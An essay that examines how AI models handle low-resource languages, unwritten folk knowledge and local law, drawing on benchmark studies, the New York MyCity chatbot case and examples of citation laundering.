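Back-translation protects the form of the language better than the meaning. Suppose a Greenlander writes *isersimavunga* to mean "I am indoors", and the first model translates it into English as "I came in". The next model, trained on that pair, learns to translate "I came in" as *isersimavunga*. The word is correct Greenlandic but is used with the wrong meaning, and a reader who sees only the Greenlandic may not notice.

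*A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) points out that back-translation also needs a good enough initial translation model, which the smallest languages often lack. It therefore explores making training sentences from grammar books. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project on translation for 1,600 languages, uses back-translation where it can find text in a language and estimates the quality of the resulting pairs with several automatic signals.

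Synthetic text can help even when the machine-translated side is in the minority language. *TransClean* (2026) reports that de Gibert and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to produce translations for several low-resource languages, and that training on these translations improved other translation systems despite the errors in the data. Output from a strong general model can improve a weak specialised one, presumably until the weaker one catches up. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes a much larger effort, in which researchers machine-translated text into many languages, producing about a trillion tokens. Small models trained on this text gave encouraging results on standard benchmarks, but the researchers call for deeper studies with tests of language quality before developers rely on such data.

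They also published the translations in a collection reserved for synthetic text, so developers can leave them out, limit their share of the training data, use them only on the input side, or discard them when a better translator appears. Machine translations on web pages have no such label.

The newspaper *Sermitsiaq* is a more encouraging example of machine translation in Greenlandic than Greenlandic Wikipedia. Polar Journal's *Greenlandic AI translator inspires small languages around the world* (2024) reports that Masaana Egede of *Sermitsiaq* is happy with the translator that the company Media Catch built for the paper. *Sermitsiaq* publishes every article in both Danish and Greenlandic and kept all its human translators, so it had staff who could recognise a wrong word ending before readers saw it, whereas Greenlandic Wikipedia mostly had no such people.

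### Keeping machine text out of the record

Closing an edition is the most drastic remedy. It stops new nonsense from appearing under Wikipedia's name, but it also removes a place where speakers might one day write, and it can't delete the copies that crawlers have already made. The Greenlandic decision reduces the loss by moving the remaining content to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions until it judges them ready.

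An edition can come out of the Incubator again. Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, had a trial edition in the Incubator for 16 years, and it lay dormant for many of them. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how a group revived the edition by recruiting and training contributors. When it became a full edition in January 2026, it had people to look after it.

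A less drastic rule would keep every machine-translated article as a draft until a speaker approves it. Whoever wants to publish an article would then have to get it approved, whereas previously an administrator had to find the bad articles and delete them. The rule works only if somebody reads the drafts. At ten minutes each, one administrator could check 48 in an eight-hour day, and machine translation can produce that many in minutes, so a small edition would also have to limit how many drafts one person may submit. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models but made an exception for machine translation from other editions. That may be reasonable with thousands of editors to catch mistakes, but a small edition that copied the rule would still allow machine translation, which is how the Greenlandic edition went wrong.

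Developers can also discard sentences that appear in many languages at once, as Thompson and colleagues suggest. This would remove most of the gambling sites in the Yiddish collection. But it would also remove religious texts, which people have carefully translated into many languages and which make up much of the reliable writing in some small languages. The filter would also have missed the Scots articles, which one person wrote in one language. So developers need to pair it with a list of sources that speakers have approved, as Katz and colleagues did.

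Books and newspapers are a source of text outside the web. They need scanning, permission from the owners and software that can read the script, and their language may be old. Most of the Yiddish books date from the last hundred years, so the forums matter as a source of the informal Yiddish that people write now. In Greenland, the equivalent could be *Sermitsiaq*, which has published in Greenlandic and Danish since 1958. Its archive would need sorting too, because an article that a person translated from Danish may follow Danish habits, including the use of *-sima-* as a past tense. Someone at the paper might still be able to tell which version of an article came first.

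## Folk knowledge: when what is true was never written down

Katz and colleagues could replace bad Yiddish web pages with thousands of scanned books, but nobody can do that for knowledge that people pass on by talk and demonstration. Aeon's *Holes in the web*, an essay by a Cornell University researcher from southern India, describes an architect who hoped to learn an old way of making limestone-based bricks, but the last artisan who knew it died before the architect could learn it. In Bengaluru, members of the Neeruganti community used to manage a chain of lakes and advise farmers on which crops suited the year's rain. People restoring the lakes now ask Neeruganti elders for help, because nobody wrote down how the system worked.

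### How practical knowledge reaches a model

Much of this knowledge is specific to one place. The Aeon essay cites a study of 12,495 uses of medicinal plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, which found that more than 75% were unique to one local language. A model therefore can't make up for missing text in that language by learning from neighbouring languages. Even a widely spoken language can have little text online. According to the essay, Tamil has more than 86 million speakers but makes up 0.04% of Common Crawl.

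When oral knowledge is written down, the writer is often an outsider. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, mentions Basilides, an early Christian teacher whose views survive only in texts by people who denounced and sometimes misrepresented them. A model trained on those texts learns the opponents' version. Modern research papers can also leave it unclear whether a healer said something or the researcher inferred it. Experts who reviewed the results of *IKTRACE* (2026), a program that looks for Indigenous knowledge in academic literature, stressed the need to state how much the community had contributed to each document.

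### What the model writes instead

A model that lacks specific information tends to give advice general enough to apply anywhere. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) contrasts "apply fertilizer appropriately" with an instruction a farmer could follow, such as 120 kg of urea per hectare at 21 and 45 days after transplanting. Vague advice is hard to mark wrong, so an annotator who has never farmed in the district will probably accept it.

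A model may also merge separate practices. If healers in one valley boil a plant's root and those in the next soak its leaves, a model that has seen one sentence about each may recommend boiling the leaves. And it may repeat a recorder's mistake. If a visiting botanist wrote down the wrong plant in 1920 and three later books copied the entry, the training data contain the mistake four times and no correction. To measure how often models repeat such mistakes, researchers would need old accounts, a community willing to correct them, and questions where the community's answer differs from the written one. No well-known test has been built this way.

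### What the tests found

General tests of factual knowledge hardly cover folk knowledge. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of such tests, criticises SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, for using English-language archives as the standard for what counts as a fact. The audit attributes SimpleQA's cluster of questions about Colombian municipalities to the interests of individual question writers.

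Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, started from community sources instead. Igbo has about 30 million speakers in Nigeria. The researchers wrote 296 questions about proverbs, food, funerals and other customs, and native speakers checked them all. One question is about what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts. Eight models answered all 296 in multiple-choice form, with four options each. For 59 of them, the models also had to explain the answer in a few sentences, and a native-speaking linguist marked the explanations.

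On those 59, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26% of the time. GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 2% of the time. Even when the researchers asked in English, only 4% of explanations were correct, so language was not the main obstacle.

Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching, but some of the gap may come from wrong options that are too easy to reject. One proverb is about sharing first with the extended family and then with the household. One of its wrong options is equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which someone who had never heard the proverb could rule out. The explanation scores also depend on a single marker, and much better models were available by the time the results came out. Still, a similar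 gap appears in *TALES* (2025), where members of Indian communities judged AI-written stories. The models showed more knowledge of local customs in their answers to direct questions than in their stories.

The Igbo test can't show whether models merge local practices. When the researchers told models to answer as a person from Imo or from Ebonyi, two Igbo states, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points. But the correct option was the same for both states, so a model that answered every question correctly for both would also have shown no difference.

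Tibetan medicine is an easier case than most folk knowledge because it has a classical text, the *Four Tantras*. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used that text to build 4,719 questions about 467 diseases. Each multiple-choice question has one answer that is right in Tibetan medicine, one that misapplies Tibetan concepts, one from Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine. Five physicians judged every question, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. The best of six models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, averaged 61% without a worked example, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 41%, compared with 25% for guessing.

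The researchers conclude that the errors drift towards other medical systems, but their main measure is weak evidence of this. It is the logarithm of the ratio of wrong answers from other systems to wrong answers from Tibetan medicine, and they count any score above zero as drift. Two of the three wrong options come from other systems, so a model that erred at random would score about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The lowest reported score was 0.48, and the highest for any model was 0.91, or about 2.5 errors from other systems for each Tibetan one.

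A follow-up experiment is more convincing. The researchers took treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly and asked it to choose among three answers, each correct in its own medical system. Four of the models chose the Tibetan answer again 72% to 85% of the time, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so only half the time. Some of the original correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but probably too few to explain such a large drop.

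Models do much better on Chinese medicine, which has a far larger written record. In *Assessing the adherence of large language models to clinical practice guidelines*, two DeepSeek models had a median accuracy score of 5, apparently the top mark, on 150 questions from official guidelines.

*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday knowledge, such as how people prepare a local dish. More than 350 researchers contributed, most of them writing in languages they speak, and native speakers checked every question. The local part has 100 two-option questions in each of 136 language varieties. A second part has four-option questions on general topics, translated from English. The best models, including some from 2026, average over 90% on both parts, but in some languages even the highest score from any model is much lower:

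| Language | Local questions (guessing gives 50%) | Translated general questions (guessing gives 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 65% | 33% |
| Idoma | 75% | 37% |
| Lingala | 72% | 92% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 76% | 95% |

The models seem to have trouble with the Ekpeye and Idoma languages themselves. They handle Lingala and Malagasy well but do worse on questions about local life, although those questions may be harder. The lowest score on local questions was 59%, in Burushaski. With only 100 questions, that is hard to distinguish from guessing. The contributors aimed for questions that an average speaker could answer, so even a perfect score would reveal little about how well a model could answer questions about a healer's or a bricklayer's trade.

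### Mushroom guides on Amazon

Wrong answers about practical knowledge can be dangerous. 404 Media's *‘Life or Death:’ AI-Generated Mushroom Foraging Books Are All Over Amazon* described mushroom cookbooks and identification guides for beginners that chatbots had apparently written, and Mollman (2023) reported the same danger in Fortune's *Mycologists warn of ‘life or death’ consequences*. The Guardian had four samples from such books checked by an AI detector, which rated them all as entirely machine-written. One book told readers to use smell and taste to identify mushrooms, according to ExplorersWeb's *Mushroom Foragers Warned Against AI-Generated Guides*, but a foraging guide told the Guardian that nobody should identify a mushroom by tasting it. Amazon removed books that 404 Media's reporter had asked about, according to The Takeout's *For The Love Of God, Don't Let AI Choose Your Mushrooms*.

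Chatbots probably wrote these books, but AI detectors make mistakes, so this is not certain. The experts warned that people could die but did not describe any actual deaths.

In a later case, the advice definitely came from a machine. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Added to Mushroom Foraging Facebook Group* reports that a chatbot added to a group for identifying mushrooms told members to cook an arsenic-accumulating species by sautéing it in butter. This generic advice is good for many edible mushrooms but dangerous for that species.

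For many species, no expert could give the right answer either. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) notes that North America has more than 5,000 species of fleshy mushroom and that scientists have never tested most of them for toxicity.

### Whether people believe it and whether it is true

Whether a community holds a belief and whether that belief is true are separate questions that need different judges. A death cap mushroom, for example, is poisonous whatever local people believe.

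The Aeon essayist's father had a tumour on his tongue that showed signs of malignancy. He avoided surgery and took a herbal mixture, and after several months the tumour disappeared. The essayist still finds it hard to believe that the mixture worked. His family can say what he took, and a practitioner of Siddha, a traditional medicine of southern India, can say whether it is a usual remedy, but neither can tell from one patient whether the mixture removed the tumour, which might have shrunk without it.

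*TreeProbe* deals with the first question. A model could get a perfect score by correctly reporting what Tibetan medicine prescribes, even if the prescriptions were useless. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* deals with the second question for herbs and supplements in cancer care. Nine general models available in April 2025 answered 27% to 62% of 26 cases correctly. A system that first looked up expert-written summaries of the evidence answered 92% correctly. That method depends on someone having tested the herb and written the summary, which has seldom happened for a remedy from one district.

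Developers who don't separate the two questions will get contradictory marks. A healer may mark "This tea is good for fever" correct because it is the usual remedy, while a doctor marks it wrong because no trial supports it. The model learns nothing useful from the average of the two marks, so developers should split the sentence into two claims, asking the healer whether the tea is the usual remedy and the doctor whether trials support it.

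Community members can also judge which questions matter. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Lalani and colleagues, 2025), community members and civil-society organisations in India helped decide which questions a health benchmark should include and how to score the answers. They know what people ask and which answers would make sense to those people, but someone with medical training still has to check whether a dose is safe. For farming advice, *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) used ratings by agronomists, who can judge a fertiliser dose but may know less than the farmer about how a particular field drains.

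### When a cheap answer replaces a full one

A farmer who can ask a chatbot has less reason to walk to an elder's house. Peterson simulated this kind of choice, and uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a narrowing of what the public knows. By that definition, information in an archive is lost if nobody thinks it is worth going there to find. Keisha and colleagues use the same term for facts that disappear from a model.

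The model represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with long tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample, or do nothing. AI samples come only from the middle of the curve, within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more the closer their sample moves public knowledge to the truth, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample earns more. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that current public knowledge covers everything there is to know.

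Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge *q* and the truth *p* by the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\int\left(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2dx}$$

After nine generations, the distance between public beliefs and the truth was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. The paper's main finding is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount. It reports 3.2 times for the half-price case, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09, so one of those figures must be wrong.

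The damage was smaller when people learned faster which samples were valuable, and minimal when AI samples reached two standard deviations from the mean. Without new generations, the tails still thinned, but the loss did not keep growing.

These numbers are not forecasts, and Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. The cut-off at 0.75 standard deviations removes more than 40% of the curve, and Peterson chose it without measuring how much real chatbots leave out. Peterson also assumes that everything in the tails is true, whereas some rare beliefs about plants are mistaken. But the model is too optimistic about folk knowledge in one respect, because it treats the full source as always available at a higher price, when nobody can buy a brickmaker's knowledge after the last brickmaker has died.

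Peterson also asked four chatbots of the time what human well-being depends on. Across all the answers, Aristotle came up 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times. When the prompt named a region, mentions were spread more evenly, scoring 0.86 instead of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. So the models could name many less famous thinkers, but only for a user who knew which region to ask about.

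A later economic model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, finds that AI can reduce what a community knows even when its answers are good. People who work out a problem for themselves also add a little to that shared knowledge, and they may stop doing so if AI solves it for them. According to an MIT summary, modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit in this model, while very accurate AI does harm. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) replies that collapse follows only if people cut their own effort sharply, and that theory alone can't establish that they will.

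### Why a community may refuse to share

Developers who lack data usually try to collect more, but the people who hold the knowledge may not agree to share it. The Ethiopian healers who keep remedies secret to protect their income would have good reason to refuse.

Participants at a workshop in Botswana drafted the CARE principles in November 2018, according to ELOKA, which works with Arctic communities on data about local knowledge. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The University of Cambridge's *CARE principles* explains that Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over it. It adds that people who work with the data should be open about how they use it to support self-determination, and should put Indigenous rights and well-being first at every stage.

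Ordinary web crawling doesn't follow the second principle. A crawler copies any public page it can reach, and a community can't easily have a folk remedy removed from a trained model. The principles are also not law. Running Wolf, who works on AI for Native American languages, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data or give them access to it. Even one elder's consent may not be enough. A Māori speaker in The Spinoff argues that information about a family or tribe is inherently collective because many people hold it at once.

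Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has put similar ideas into practice. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) reports that it used decades of radio archives to build software that transcribes spoken Māori with 92% accuracy. Technology companies then tried to buy rights to the data, and Te Hiku refused. *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* (Gazibara) quotes Te Hiku's Peter-Lucas Jones, who recalled that the colonisers had beaten the language out of people's grandparents: "And now they want to sell our language back to us". Te Hiku uses only recordings that people contributed with full consent, about 1,000 hours. The contributors keep ownership, and the licence forbids using the tools for surveillance or discrimination.

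The case for recording folk knowledge anyway is that the people who hold it are dying. If a community refuses today, the knowledge may be gone in 20 years, and the community's own grandchildren would lose the most. Te Hiku's practice supports this argument. It has spent 30 years recording elders, with special attention to dialects that have few recordings, according to McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty*. Te Hiku accepts recording but objects to losing control of the recordings. Its Papa Reo project aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools on the same terms, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

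The choice is harder when the holders want no recording at all. An unrecorded remedy is lost when the last healer who knows it dies, but a published one can't be made secret again. A sealed recording that the community could open later would preserve the remedy and delay the loss of secrecy, provided the healer trusts whoever keeps it. While it stayed sealed, the chatbots that outsiders use would still give generic answers. For a craft like brickmaking, even a good recording may leave out what an apprentice would learn by handling the lime.

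## Local law: when the answer exists but is hard to find

A by-law has an official text, unlike a remedy that may exist only in a healer's memory, and a council that prosecutes someone under a by-law must be able to produce that text. The difficulty is finding the right text and working out whether it still applies. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States, several companies host city and county codes on their own websites, and no central list shows which site has which town's code. State, county and city rules can also overlap, and which one controls may depend on the subject. Elsewhere, the text may be behind a paywall or in a language the reader doesn't know, and a later court decision can change a by-law's effect without changing its text.

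### One question about a dog

Suppose that on 20 September 2026 a woman in a small English town let her dog run around the park trailing a long lead that nobody was holding. At the time, the by-law said dogs must be on a lead from May to September. On 1 November the council removed September from that period. In late November she asks a chatbot whether she broke the law.

The chatbot needs her location to answer correctly. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) shows that models infer this partly from the language of the question, and can give a fluent answer for the wrong jurisdiction. A question in English could come from Ohio, and a model trained on far more American law than British may describe an American leash law. Naming the town should prevent most of these mistakes.

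The model also has to choose the right text. Many English councils copy the ministry's model by-laws, so an AI model that has never seen this town's by-law could still guess most of its wording, but not the months it specifies. Councils can also restrict dogs through a public spaces protection order, made under a 2014 Act. While the order is in force, a by-law that prohibits the same thing in the same place has no effect.

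The woman needs the version from September. The law in force at the time of the events usually governs, as *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains, although newer provisions sometimes apply to earlier events. A model that relies on the newest text will answer that she did nothing wrong. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models for this kind of mistake, using expert-checked questions about amended statutes. Even the best models tested, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, frequently applied the recent version when the old one applied. A model whose training data ended in October might get the woman's case right by accident, because that data would include only the old rule.

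The by-law might also exempt assistance dogs, or define "the park" by a map that leaves out the field by the river. A web crawler that copied only the text would have missed the map.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether a dog is "on a lead" if nobody is holding the other end. A magistrates' court may have ruled on this before, but its decision would be hard to find and would not bind other courts. A High Court ruling would bind the magistrates, and it might concern another town's by-law with the same wording. A model trained mostly on American cases may instead cite an Ohio ruling, which has no authority in England.

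### Error rates by court and by place

No well-known test measures how often models get by-laws wrong. Peskoff and colleagues point out that none of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a widely used collection of legal tests, involves local ordinances. The available error rates cover statutes and higher-court decisions, which people write about much more often than by-laws.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first systematic measurements. They asked four models about randomly chosen American federal cases, and the error rate on questions with a checkable answer ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The table gives GPT-4's error rates when the prompt contained no worked examples:

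| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| What did the court hold? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

For the last row, the researchers asked each question twice and counted contradictions. A contradiction means at least one answer is wrong, but this method misses errors repeated in both answers, so the figures are minimums.

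Dahl and colleagues conclude that errors increase towards the lower courts. GPT-4 did best on the Supreme Court overall, but the table shows no consistent difference between appeals and district courts. Errors in the top row rise steeply partly because there is only one Supreme Court to choose from, but 13 federal appeals courts and 94 district courts. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's error rate on citations was higher for the Supreme Court (69%) than for district courts (27%).

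The evidence that fame helps is stronger. Three of the four models made far fewer errors on roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. The models also did well on the appeals courts covering California and New York, and tended to do worse on those in the middle of the country. But they did worst on the District of Columbia's appeals court, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

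These models are long out of date, but later ones also did better in some places than others. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) took 100 legal problems posted on Reddit, removed any sign of where they came from, and asked three models from late 2024 to name and summarise the law that applied in each of three cities. Two lawyers then looked up the laws.

| City | Any error | Major error |
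|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The models usually named a real law but got the section or its content wrong. They almost never invented a law. In Sydney, 39% of the answers that cited Australia's national employment act contained an error, while all 32 answers that cited the state's tenancy act did.

Curran and colleagues suggest that models know less about smaller jurisdictions because people write less about them. The Australian comparison supports this, but the models made more errors on English law than on Californian law, even though England has more people. California also puts much of its law into a few large codes, so the models had fewer laws to keep apart. They cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London.

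*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 expert-reviewed questions about law in Spanish, without giving them access to sources. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, none averaged more than 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. Stronger models were available by the time the results came out in October.

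The 45% score compares the facts in an answer with those in an expert's, so it is not the share of answers that were right. A true statement lowers the score if the expert left it out. The citations are clearer evidence of trouble, since only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

The models were weakest on administrative and procedural law, scoring 71% on multiple-choice questions compared with 81% on labour law. This matters for by-laws, since disputes about them often depend on a public body's powers and procedures. But the comparison is slightly unfair, because some of the administrative questions required a document the researchers had not supplied.

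Models also tend to be more accurate about legislation than about court decisions. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found errors in 14.8% of the models' mentions of laws and 66.9% of their mentions of precedents. A model might therefore state the dog by-law correctly but be wrong about how a court has interpreted it.

### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

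The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to the model, so the model doesn't have to recall the by-law from its training. In the Japanese study, every model made fewer errors when the prompt included the relevant statutes.

American legal publishers sell research tools that work this way, and some advertised them as free of invented answers. For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools and had legal experts grade the answers by hand. An answer counted as false if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it.

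| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 41% | 19% |
| False answers | about 17% | about 33% | about 17% |
| *Causes of the false answers:* | | | |
| Search missed the best source | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Some false answers had more than one cause. The remaining answers were incomplete, which is how Ask Practical Law AI gave so few accurate answers without giving many false ones. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, so lawyers' everyday questions may produce fewer errors. The publishers have also changed their products since.

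If the town's by-law is missing from the collection, the search program will probably return the most similar text it has, which could be a neighbouring town's by-law. The model may then give a well-sourced answer that applies to a park in that town instead of the one the user asked about.

Even a complete collection contains law that no longer applies. Lexis+ AI described a California ruling on car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Deleting old texts would prevent this mistake, but the woman in the park needs the old text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research showing that a search through current texts alone returns the wrong version of a provision. *Asking For An Old Friend* got its best results with a date filter, which limits the search to versions in force on the relevant day. The filter needs a start and end date for every version,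 and somebody has to work out which day is relevant.

Models also find the right documents and misread them. Ask Practical Law AI gave "undue burden" as the current standard for abortion laws in American courts, though the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed that change, and one mentioned it in the title.

These problems remained in 2026. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial tools and STARA, a research system that supplies each provision with its definitions and cross-references, on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the 50 states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly, Lexis's 64% and STARA 83%, compared with the 50% that answering yes to every question would have scored.

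Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling the answer key. When the researchers checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that many were provisions the lawyers had missed. Correcting the key raised STARA's score to 92%. That figure isn't comparable with the scores of 58% and 64%, because the researchers, some of whom had helped to build STARA, did not recheck the commercial tools' answers in the same way. It may also be slightly too high, because STARA would not lose marks for missing a provision that the lawyers had also missed.

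Tests outside the United States are still small. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) contains 317 questions about Luxembourg's civil law, in French, and the European Union's data protection regulation, in English. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which uses the same questions, classifies only three of them as specific to a jurisdiction or a time. A system could therefore do very well on this test without being able to tell an older version of a by-law from a newer one.

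### New York's chatbot for businesses

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners check city rules, as part of its MyCity digital services programme. Reporters from two non-profit newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, tested it in early 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it wrongly answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It also answered that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, although the city prohibits this with rare exceptions. It answered that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

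The answers about vouchers and cash would have been correct in many other American cities. A model that has learned the common rule and doesn't find the local exception will make these mistakes, though nobody outside the project has shown that this was the cause. The advice about tips needs another explanation, because federal law also forbids employers from keeping tips. The reporters chose their own questions, so their findings don't give an error rate.

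Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City's AI chatbot*, reported for the Associated Press that the city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. Officials improved some answers, limited what users could ask, and added a warning not to use the responses as legal advice. A careful business owner therefore still had to look up the rule, which was the work the chatbot was supposed to save. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recorded panel discussion in which Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, said "That can't happen to government" about an airline chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds.

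In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. That was a small part of the $100 million the city had spent on MyCity, which the New York City Comptroller (2026) judged to be poorly managed.

New York has thousands of lawyers and several newsrooms that can test a chatbot. In a small town, wrong advice about the by-laws could stay online for years before anyone who knew better read it.

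### Who can check the answer

The person asking a legal question is usually the least able to check the answer. People without lawyers often describe their problem in everyday terms or start from a popular misconception, and *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may build its answer on the mistake. Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 when particular Supreme Court cases had been overruled. None of them had been, but GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time. The tools that Magesh and colleagues tested handled false premises much better, but publishers sell them to lawyers.

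A lawyer can open and read every cited source, but this uses up much of the time the tool saved. Some lawyers skip this step and have filed court documents that cite invented cases. Asking several models instead takes little effort but is unreliable. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of all 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model, because models that got a question wrong tended to give the same wrong answer.

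In the case of the dog, the question about the trailing lead is for a solicitor and, in the end, a court. But the council's clerk can say which by-law was in force on 20 September and whether a protection order covered the park. The clerk's information is the easiest to make available to everyone, because the council already has the documents.

### Official databases and their limits

A council could publish every version of each by-law in machine-readable form, with the dates it started and stopped applying and links to any order that displaces it. Existing formats such as LegalRuleML can record separately when a rule is in force, when it takes effect and which events it applies to. Britain's official legislation website already shows many Acts as they stood on a past date and lets programs download the text, but it generally does not include councils' by-laws.

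The closest equivalent for local law is LOCUS, an American collection built by Peskoff and colleagues. They gathered the legal codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages, and used software to convert the page images to text. This cost about $2,100, at 30 cents per 1,000 pages. Collecting the files was harder, because the publishers' websites are designed for reading one page at a time, and some block automated downloads.

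LOCUS is a research collection, and no council vouches for its text. The public version covers 2,309 of 3,144 counties and includes only one code for each, the longer of the county's own and its largest city's. Residents of smaller towns won't find their town's code there. Peskoff and colleagues also say that LOCUS does not determine which authority's rule controls.

A one-off collection also goes out of date. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) provides the codes of all 50 states as they stood in 2023. Keeping a by-law current means applying each amendment to the text, and a small council might want to leave this to a model. In research cited by *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, models reproduced the correct new text exactly for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A misplaced comma would fail this strict test, but so would a more serious error, such as "September"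 in place of "August". The clerk could catch the wrong month in a minute by comparing the old by-law, the amendment and the new text, without knowing any other law.

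## How a false claim acquires sources

A resident who can't look through the council's files will probably judge an answer about a by-law by its sources. Most people who ask about a plant remedy, or about a word in a language they don't speak, have to do the same. This habit is unsafe because citation laundering makes unsupported claims look well sourced.

Three faults can make a false claim look sourced. An invented reference names a work that doesn't exist. A mismatched citation names a real work that doesn't contain the claim. In circular sourcing, every work exists and contains the claim, but each repeats it from another or from the same unsupported text. A reader who opens every link will notice an invented reference but may mistake circular sourcing for confirmation.

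### From one wrong answer to three links

Suppose a chatbot merges the remedies of two neighbouring valleys and answers that healers boil a plant's leaves, when in fact they boil only its root. The mistake could spread like this:

1. The owner of a website about herbal teas asks the chatbot for an article and publishes it. The article states that local healers boil the leaves.
2. A volunteer who is writing a Wikipedia article about the plant finds the website and cites it.
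3. The owner of another website rewrites the Wikipedia article without mentioning where it came from.
4. A student asks a different chatbot, which searches the web, finds all three pages and answers that healers boil the leaves, with three links.
5. The student repeats the claim in a thesis, and the next writer cites the thesis because it looks more authoritative than a website about tea.

Nobody in this chain has to lie, and only the first chatbot has to make a mistake.

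The French news outlet Next has listed about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia already contains more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). The sentences that cite these sites may be true, but the references give readers little reason to think so.

Copying between encyclopedias is also common. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Musk's AI model Grok. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, explains that it started from hundreds of thousands of copied Wikipedia articles and added material from elsewhere on the web. When the two encyclopedias agree, a reader may therefore have only one source. Adair, a journalist, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him and none in Wikipedia's. A second Grokipedia article merged his career with that of a baseball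 player of the same name who died in 2002, much as the chatbot merged the two valleys' remedies. Both Grokipedia articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok".

### A loop that needs no retraining

In the experiments on model collapse, errors passed from one model to the next through training data, a process that can take months in practice. But a chatbot that searches the web can pick up an error as soon as a search engine lists the page that contains it.

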